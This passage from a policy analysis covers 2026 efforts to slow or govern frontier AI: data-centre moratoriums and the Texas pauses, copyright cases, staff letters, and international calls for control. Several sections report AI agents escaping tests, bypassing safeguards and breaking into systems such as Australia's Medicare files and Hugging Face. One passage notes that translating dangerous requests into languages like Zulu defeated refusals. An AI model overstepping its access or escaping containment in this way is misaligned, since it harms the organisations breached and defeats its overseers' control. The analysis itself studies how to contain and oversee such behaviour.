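SemiAnalysis counts only legal pauses, so it misses projects that developers abandoned because they expected opposition. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images, which give a broader picture. It found that developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity between July and September 2026, 28 percent less than in the previous quarter. But October was the second-busiest month on record.

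Opposition is also hard to separate from other causes of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide that year could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. SemiAnalysis disputed such claims, though it acknowledged that some projects were badly delayed, including an Oracle site that had slipped to 2029. If a developer is already waiting two years for a transformer, a town that takes one of those years to issue a permit adds no further delay.

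### The Texas pause

State governments can do more than towns. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused new AI data centres for up to a year. This was the first statewide pause in the country, according to *New York becomes first state to freeze new AI data centers* (Chu, 2026). SemiAnalysis expects the pause to delay 0.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Texas mattered far more because so many developers wanted to build there.

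On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the main Texas grid. ERCOT, which operates the grid, could not approve any more of them until the audit was complete. Requests for new connections had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. Abbott demanded information about each project's tax breaks, power, water, owners and effects on its neighbours, but not about the models anyone would train there (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026).

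ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, suspended its first joint study of large connection requests and stopped giving data centres that use 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. It expected the checks to take several months but less than nine, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). The law firm stressed that the governor's audit order was not a moratorium on development.

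About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that projects there might be exempt from the pause. A site that generated all its own electricity and never connected to the grid might also be exempt.

Abbott largely closed these gaps on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency handles air-pollution permits, which a site with its own gas generators would normally need. The law firm Bracewell thought the halt applied even to projects outside ERCOT's queue. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order had no fixed end date.

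The permit halt lasted eight weeks and was incomplete. HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed in October that some construction permits were still getting through. The agency suspended those permits and switched off its automated filing system. It had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, although ERCOT's findings were not due until 10 December.

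The grid pause has lasted longer. As of 28 November, almost four months after it began, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it. But the same article suggests that the pause affected far fewer real projects than the queue's size implied. ERCOT had already excluded 373 projects, totalling about 302 gigawatts, from its first study. If the audit removes speculative requests, serious developers may eventually get their connections sooner.

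Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. She takes office on 19 January 2027. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and Cleanview calculates that these states hold 41 percent of the capacity planned in the United States. SemiAnalysis has said it would worry about a strict statewide moratorium that also covered sites with their own power. So far, local opposition has delayed only individual sites, but it could begin to delay frontier AI development as a whole if several of these states adopted such a moratorium at the same time.

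### Whether the building moved elsewhere

Blocking a site does little to slow a developer that can build the same data centre in the next county. Some local governments expect developers to look for sites nearby. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby towns, though nobody had asked to build in Harpersville. According to the study of Georgia, wealthy neighbourhoods can organise quickly to block a project, while poorer ones may end up with the noise and traffic.

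Texas does not seem to have lost much business at first. InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), which summarises research by the firm datacenterHawk, reports that North American companies leased a record 13.5 gigawatts in the third quarter, when both Texas pauses began. Three of the four busiest markets in the world were in Texas. In October, with both pauses in force, builders started a 450-megawatt project for Microsoft in Abilene, Texas. Many of these leases and buildings must have been planned long before August, so they are weak evidence of where companies will go next.

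There is some evidence that data centres are moving north in Europe. The Nordic countries accounted for 49 percent of European leasing in the first nine months of 2026, against 23 percent for the traditional centres of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Cheap power and cold weather would attract data centres to the north in any case, and they can face opposition there too. Google had to halt work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

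Archie Hall of The Economist, who visited Michigan and Ohio, guesses that moratoriums will affect where companies build data centres more than whether they build them. That seems likely while most states still welcome data centres. But an independent review for the city of Colorado Springs found almost no national data on what different local rules achieve, according to The Insider. To test Hall's guess, researchers could follow each blocked project and record whether its developer built the same capacity elsewhere, and how much later.

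A company that loses a site after a year of preparation has to find land and power again, which takes time even when it succeeds. There is also less spare capacity to rent in the meantime, as worldwide vacancy in rental data centres fell from 3.5 percent to 1.8 percent in a year.

### Copyright suits and the price of books

In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic in California for copying their books without permission. The following June, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was "fair use", an exception to copyright in American law, and that scanning printed books the company had bought was too. But he found that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million copies it had downloaded from pirate sites.

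That part of the ruling exposed the company to damages under American law of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright holders, and the final list contained about 480,000 books, so the theoretical maximum was more than $70 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files.

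Anthropic did not have to withdraw or retrain any model, and it released Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 while the case was in progress. The suit probably made developers more careful about where they get books, though Anthropic had begun to change earlier. It hired a former Google books executive in February 2024 and went on to buy millions of printed copies to scan. The suit mainly raised what Anthropic paid for books, through a settlement equal to a little more than eight days' revenue at the rate it was earning in July 2026.

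Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour, but mainly because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He thought other authors might win if they could show that AI-generated books were flooding the market. If such a claim succeeded, developers might need licences to train on books, not just lawfully obtained copies.

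European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works used to train it. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, finding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and that storing them in a model's parameters was itself copying. The same month, in a case brought by Getty Images, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model did not contain copies of the works used to train it.

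The Munich court's reasoning could affect training more than Anthropic's settlement did, because removing a memorised song from a model's billions of parameters is much harder than deleting a pirated book from a server. If higher courts agreed with the Munich judges, developers would have to buy licences, prevent memorisation during training or risk an order against the model. Most would probably buy licences where they could, since licensing a song costs much less than delaying a model.

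### The Medicare files and the Australian parliament

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, and in October OpenAI answered questions at a parliamentary hearing.

The gap between June and September is the most troubling part, because a prompt warning about the Australian incident might have led other organisations to check their systems before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI may have been slow to tell the government, or slow to notice what its agent had done. A failure to notice would be at least as worrying, and it would fit Commissioner Virkkunen's later remark that developers don't always know what their agents are doing. A parliamentary inquiry is well suited to finding out which it was, because members can ask for dates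 and documents and put the answers on the public record.

Australia's ordinary privacy rules are less useful here. They require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and give it 30 days to assess a suspected one. But a health agency cannot assess an intrusion it does not know about. A country of Australia's size could fill this gap on its own by requiring AI developers to report their agents' intrusions to the victim within a few days.

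Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, but a hearing cannot delay a model. The committees can only recommend new laws or penalties. Governments are supposed to reply to a Senate committee within three months and to a House committee within six, and they often take longer.

Hearings can still hurt a company that depends on the country. In November 2023 a network failure cut off about ten million customers of Optus, an Australian telephone company. Its chief executive faced a Senate hearing nine days later and resigned the following Monday. OpenAI depends much less on Australia than Optus did.

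A foreign chief executive can also refuse to appear before a parliament. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg refused to attend a joint hearing in London held by members of nine national parliaments, and Facebook sent a more junior executive. The British committee did use its powers to obtain internal Facebook papers from an American businessman who was visiting London, and then published them. A parliament's legal power over a developer may therefore depend on who is in the country at the time.

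### "Pacing the Frontier" and the power of staff

Developers' employees know more about unreleased models than any parliament does, and companies compete fiercely to hire them. In the July 2026 staff letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees tried to use this leverage to influence how fast companies develop frontier AI.

Two months later, executives at American developers called for a slower pace themselves. The letter may have made this easier by showing them that some of their own staff would support it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by their models that summer, which gave the executives another reason to change their position. A company can also call for restraint without pausing its own training.

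That July, the American government's priority was deciding which organisations could use new models, as it had done since the June cut-off. These decisions can delay a product for some customers without slowing the research behind it, so they did not address the letter's concern about pace.

Earlier protests suggest that staff have most influence when they can refuse to do a specific job. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google let its contract expire the following year, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise less than seven years later.

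The industry's most effective staff letter sought to reinstate a chief executive rather than to slow development. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. The threat worked because almost everyone made it and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Employees who want slower development would find it harder to make the same threat, since most of the jobs that pay as well are at other companies racing to build the same technology.

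If enough researchers at one company did stop work, they would delay that company's next model but leave its rivals free to continue. Staff at several developers could reduce this problem by agreeing to stop only if staff elsewhere did too. They would need to trust people at competing companies, and they would have little influence over companies in China.

### Whether delay favours the largest companies

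A common objection to these methods is that large companies can withstand delays that small ones cannot. The day after the November elections, shares in CoreWeave and IREN, which rent out AI computing power, fell by 9.9 and 11.2 percent. Microsoft's rose by 6.7 percent and Amazon's by 6.1 percent, according to The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*. Investors evidently thought that political opposition would hurt the smaller companies more, although the elections also affected much else in the economy.

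The contracts help explain why, because some customers can cancel a lease if the data centre opens late, Hindustan Times reports. A small builder may then still owe its lenders after its tenant has left. First-time developers account for almost half of the planned American capacity. Under a draft rule in Texas, a large project that withdrew from the grid study would get back only a fifth of its remaining deposit. Amazon could absorb that loss more easily than a company with a single site.

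A copyright lawsuit can close a small AI company but is less of a threat to a large one. Ross Intelligence, a small company that built an AI tool for legal research, closed in early 2021 because it could not afford to keep fighting a lawsuit from the publisher Thomson Reuters. The court did not rule on Ross's fair use defence until 2025. Anthropic, a much larger company, paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit and continued to grow.

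But the builders that suffer from late permits mostly supply frontier developers rather than compete with them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, so a builder's delay can delay them too. Even the largest cloud companies now rent more data-centre capacity (52 gigawatts) than they own (39 gigawatts), according to InfoCom. Delays probably hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google, which has its own data centres.

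Governments can also limit the harm to small companies by applying rules only to projects above a certain size. ERCOT's joint study covers connections of 75 megawatts or more, and the New York legislature's original bill would have exempted data centres below 20 megawatts. Either threshold would exempt a small data centre built by a university or local business. A threshold does not help a small company building a very large site, but slowing frontier training would require delaying such sites whoever owned them.

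## The 2026 calls for international control of frontier AI

Governments issued three appeals for international rules on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. Norway and Finland launched the first in September, France followed in early November, and Barbados and the United Nations made the third two weeks later. All three were voluntary and came after a summer in which AI models under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

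### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The call responded to cases where AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission, the best known of which was the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* says that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents. Two weeks before the launch, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade.

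*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) sets out its signatories' three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expert help. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

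The first demand is addressed to companies, but only governments can make a test mandatory for every company, and the signatories did not promise to do so. The incidents that prompted the demand included an escape by OpenAI's agents during a test, before anyone had deployed them. More testing without better containment could therefore lead to more escapes.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, addressed containment in an open letter on 13 October. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and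 Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures and not a threat to human existence. But better containment can remedy engineering failures, so someone could accept his view of the incidents and still support the letter.

The leaders did not ask for a pause or slower development, although the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slowdown days earlier. This probably made it easier to collect signatures. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country wanted to use AI effectively as well as guard against its risks, and governments such as Kenya's have reason to fear that a slowdown would leave them behind. The text says that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

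Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, does not create an agency and does not specify which capabilities should trigger a meeting. Governments would have to agree on which capabilities make a model dangerous, who measures them and what governments may decide when they meet. They would also have to meet quickly. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 40 percent in the two months it might take to arrange a summit.

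### Who signed the Call for Control

Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed at the launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, on behalf of 20 states and the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21, so either another state had joined or the count included Finland twice.

The 20 states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By a rough estimate, they produce a seventh of the world's output, which would make them a substantial market if they set conditions together. Taking part in the American-led Pax Silica did not stop Australia, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Singapore from signing. But the Netherlands was the only one of the four main chip-supplying countries to sign. All the Nordic countries signed except Sweden.

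The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch either, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Britain's absence is surprising because its AI Security Institute has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other public body. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chaired the G20 in 2027, so he may have preferred to lead his own initiative. He may also have been wary of annoying the Trump administration, which had stopped American developers from giving the institute early access to their models and lifted the block only on 11 October.

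By the third week of November, 32 states and the Commission had signed the Call, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The count was published without names, so it is unclear whether France was one of the twelve newcomers. France had cited the Call approvingly in its own declaration earlier that month, but that did not make it a signatory.

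Thirty-two states are about 17 percent of the UN's members, or half the 64 at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a new norm to spread by itself. If states keep joining at the rate of the first two months, the count will reach 64 around the end of April 2027. It could well take longer, since the most willing governments usually sign first.

The comparison also makes the Call look stronger than it is, because the theory concerns states that have adopted a norm, and most signatories do not yet require at home what they ask of companies. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated. A signatory such as Canada could pass a similar law without waiting for a UN institution. Ten or fifteen signatories passing such laws would give developers more reason to pay attention than another thirty governments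 signing the Call.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The official text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), builds on the Nordic appeal and on earlier promises by AI companies. Unlike the Nordic appeal, developers signed it and accepted specific commitments.

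ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. The signatories will develop a common way to evaluate frontier models, drawing on an existing international network of government testing bodies. They will check especially whether models can help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and look for signs that people could lose control of a model. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

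They also promise earlier warnings about serious incidents, and will study whether to set up a special international mechanism for such incidents. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Developers will disclose their models' known risks, build ways to shut the models down and let qualified outsiders evaluate them.

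The shutdown promise is easiest to keep for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both signed, have published the weights of many of their models. They can stop offering these models but cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies as the first signatories. The states were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and all except France had already signed the Nordic appeal. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting without signing. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also attended, but their countries were not among the first signatories. According to the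 news agency dpa's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, the French list of participants named no official representative of the EU, which makes many of the relevant rules.

The number of governments roughly tripled in two weeks, while hardly any more developers joined. Gill counted 17 states and ten developers by the third week of November, and on 23 November Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The two totals may not be directly comparable, because Gill counted states and companies and Macron counted people, but the pattern holds for both.

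Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call is too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk, so a developer that finds its model helps people make weapons could publish a general warning and still release it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

### Macron's condition for market access

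Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets, as reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Governments would then be using their market power to back the principles, and developers would find that much harder to ignore than an appeal.

Google or Meta would probably sign rather than lose the French and Canadian markets, because promises this general would change little about how they work. It would take a larger combined market to get developers to accept principles specific enough to change a model.

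France could not easily impose the condition alone because EU members share a single market. The AI Act already imposes similar duties in that market and backs them with fines, so Macron's condition would add most in countries outside the EU, such as Canada. But in June 2025 Canada withdrew a tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, so the US government would have reason to expect that similar pressure could work again.

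### The Bridgetown summit

Back in August 2025, the General Assembly had created two UN bodies for discussing AI, a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first dialogue took place in July 2026. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that, according to Secretary-General António Guterres, 111 of the countries present had never taken part in discussions on the subject before. In an interview published in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill said that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, compared with about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

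The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November, was meant to use this interest. Barbados has long argued that the countries most exposed to a global problem should help decide how to deal with it. The organisers did not plan to negotiate a text. Norway and Finland were to send ministers, and the United States a senior diplomat. Chinese experts were also expected.

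Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres used his speech to ask governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight. At the closing press conference, he asked them to "begin discussions" on a framework. The second request is much easier to satisfy, since a government could do so by attending a single meeting.

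The framework would include coordinated testing, minimum standards of transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models. Gill describes it as neither a treaty nor uniform regulations. Countries would keep their own rules but use the same terms, run comparable tests and learn from one another's incidents and near misses. They might use insurance to manage the remaining risks. Comparable tests would help small states most, because a government with few specialists could rely on results from Singapore or Britain instead of repeating the work.

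Gill also wants to discuss harm from any badly deployed AI, not just frontier models. That makes the subject relevant to many more governments, but it could also draw attention away from the few companies that build the most dangerous systems, as happened at the AI summits after Bletchley Park.

### Mottley's demands and the proposed fund

The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, made two more specific demands at the summit. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that she wants an AI developer to pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. She also wants governments to buy only AI systems they can switch off.

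Barbados could pass a liability law on its own, and the bank could then sue in a local court. But if the developer had no property in Barbados, the bank would need an American court to enforce the judgment. That court might doubt that Barbados had jurisdiction over a company whose agent had reached the bank by accident. The work on cross-border liability that governments promised in Paris could help if it led them to recognise one another's judgments in such cases.

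An off switch would help a ministry quickly stop an AI agent running inside its payment or port systems. It would not help in Mottley's example of the bank, because the attacking agent could be running in a test abroad under a contract that Barbados was not party to. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so losing its business would matter little to a developer. But an off switch is fairly easy to ask for, and several Caribbean governments could put the same clause in their contracts. Small states in the eastern Caribbean have bought medicines jointly since the 1980s to get better terms from much larger suppliers.

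Guterres has also proposed a global fund to help countries build their capacity to use and test AI. Gill cited figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report* that show the need: rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six. The fund is meant to start with about $3 billion, which OpenAI would earn in 16 days at the annual rate reported in September. The hosts' closing declaration did not name any donors to the fund.

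The UN's scientific panel published a paper on the same subject the day before the summit, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026). The paper stresses the value of testing models in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

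This kind of testing could also protect people elsewhere. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 often answered dangerous requests translated into languages such as Zulu, although it refused almost all of the same requests in English. Anyone with translation software can exploit such gaps. South African testers could find these gaps more easily than most engineers in California, so a laboratory in Pretoria could offer a frontier developer something useful in return for access.

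### The American and Chinese responses

The American government rejected global AI governance well before these appeals. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to gain centralised control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two days before Norway and Finland launched their appeal, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

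Eight days after the launch, the White House offered an accord as an alternative. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, committing to voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement. But Washington did not boycott the international meetings, and it let American developers resume giving Britain's testers early access. It seems willing to cooperate when it can set the terms and withdraw later, but not to give an international body authority over American companies.

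China's position is less clear. It has argued since 2023 that the UN should take the lead in governing AI, and it voted for the scientific panel. In 2025 it also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organisation. But it was not among the first signatories of the Nordic appeal or the Paris Call. The demand for verification may be one reason, since inspectors could learn how much computing power Chinese developers have and where they got their chips. Beijing may also dislike signing a text that Western governments wrote. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either power had committed to the Bridgetown framework.

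The US and Chinese governments have preferred to talk to each other. Their officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, and Axios reported that they agreed on one after Trump and Xi Jinping met later that week. Unlike any of the wider appeals, such a channel includes both of the states that matter most for frontier training, but it leaves everyone else out. Middle powers could reasonably ask the two governments to pass on warnings about any incident that affects them, which is a much smaller request than a seat in the talks.

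### Why some developers want rules

At the G7 summit in June, three months before the Nordic appeal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing and give impartial advice on risks, Broadband Breakfast reports. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", though he also wanted it to spread faster in poorer countries. Other executives, including the heads of Nvidia and Meta, want to press ahead at full speed, according to the Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

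A careful developer has a commercial reason to want common rules, since it loses fewer customers by running extra tests when its rivals have to run them too. A less careful developer may also favour an international forum, because talks could take years and give governments a reason to postpone stricter national laws. Public support for a forum therefore doesn't show whether a developer is careful. Support for a binding rule that the developer's own next model might not meet would be better evidence.

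Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic were also among the first to sign the Paris Call. The other four, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, may have preferred to make promises only to their own government, or may have objected to the Paris provisions on public disclosure and cross-border liability. Fear of penalties is an unlikely reason, because both documents are voluntary.

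### Enforcing existing law instead

Matthias Spielkamp, the head of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, told the news agency dpa that the Nordic appeal could waste time, because negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years and companies could carry on as before in the meantime. He thinks governments are losing control of the companies, not the technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing European rules and laws against hacking. He believes that prison sentences for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

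The European record gives him some support. The Commission gained its powers over developers in August, but by early December it had not fined any of them under the AI Act or announced a formal investigation. The talks on autonomous weapons are also concerning, since they have gone on for twelve years while armies kept developing the weapons.

But existing law is weaker than Spielkamp suggests. The EU's directive on attacks against computer systems covers intentional acts, and prosecutors would struggle to show that an executive intended an agent to escape from a test. The largest fine OpenAI could have faced under the AI Act in December 2026 was probably about $400 million, or 3 percent of its reported 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Even if she is right about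 Europe, enforcement that dealt only with harm in the EU would do little for countries outside it, such as Kenya and Australia, which have no comparable law.

Supporters of international cooperation can reply that much of it does not need a treaty. The network of testing bodies mentioned in the Paris Call has run joint exercises since 2024, and its members can compare their results. Governments could also agree to warn one another about serious incidents within, say, three days. Such a warning might have helped Australia, which learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had opened Medicare files in June.

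A warning system would still depend on enforcement, because governments can share only what developers tell them. The Commission is probably the only one of the Nordic appeal's first signatories with strong legal powers to demand such information. If it used those powers consistently and shared whatever confidentiality rules allowed, other signatories would benefit from European law without passing laws of their own. Spielkamp's demand for enforcement and the Nordic demand for shared reports would then support each other. The Commission's small AI Office would have to do much of the work.

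### What had changed by December 2026

By early December, the appeals had gathered many signatures, but no government had publicly proposed the capability thresholds that would trigger an international meeting, and the institution that would convene it had not been created. There was also no public sign that the signatories of the Paris Call had opened their repository of test results or set up their incident mechanism, though they had had only a month. There is no public evidence that any developer delayed or changed a model because of the appeals.

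Most of the practical progress came from elsewhere. A UN-backed network had 27 centres in five regions to help countries build AI skills, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute could again test American models before their release, which probably matters more for frontier safety than anything else achieved that autumn. But that depended on a decision that Washington had made and could reverse.

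Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework he wanted by November 2027. Governments can work on it at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and at an AI summit in Switzerland in June. The G20 summit in Manchester, where Burnham hopes to reach an agreement, is in December 2027, just after Guterres's deadline.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could remove anything it disliked. A modest agreement on testing has the best chance of surviving. Burnham has offered the expertise of Britain's institute, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has offered that of Japan's, but she insists that countries may supervise models in different ways. The United States already belongs to the network of testing bodies, and could accept comparable tests without giving anyone else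 the power to stop a release.
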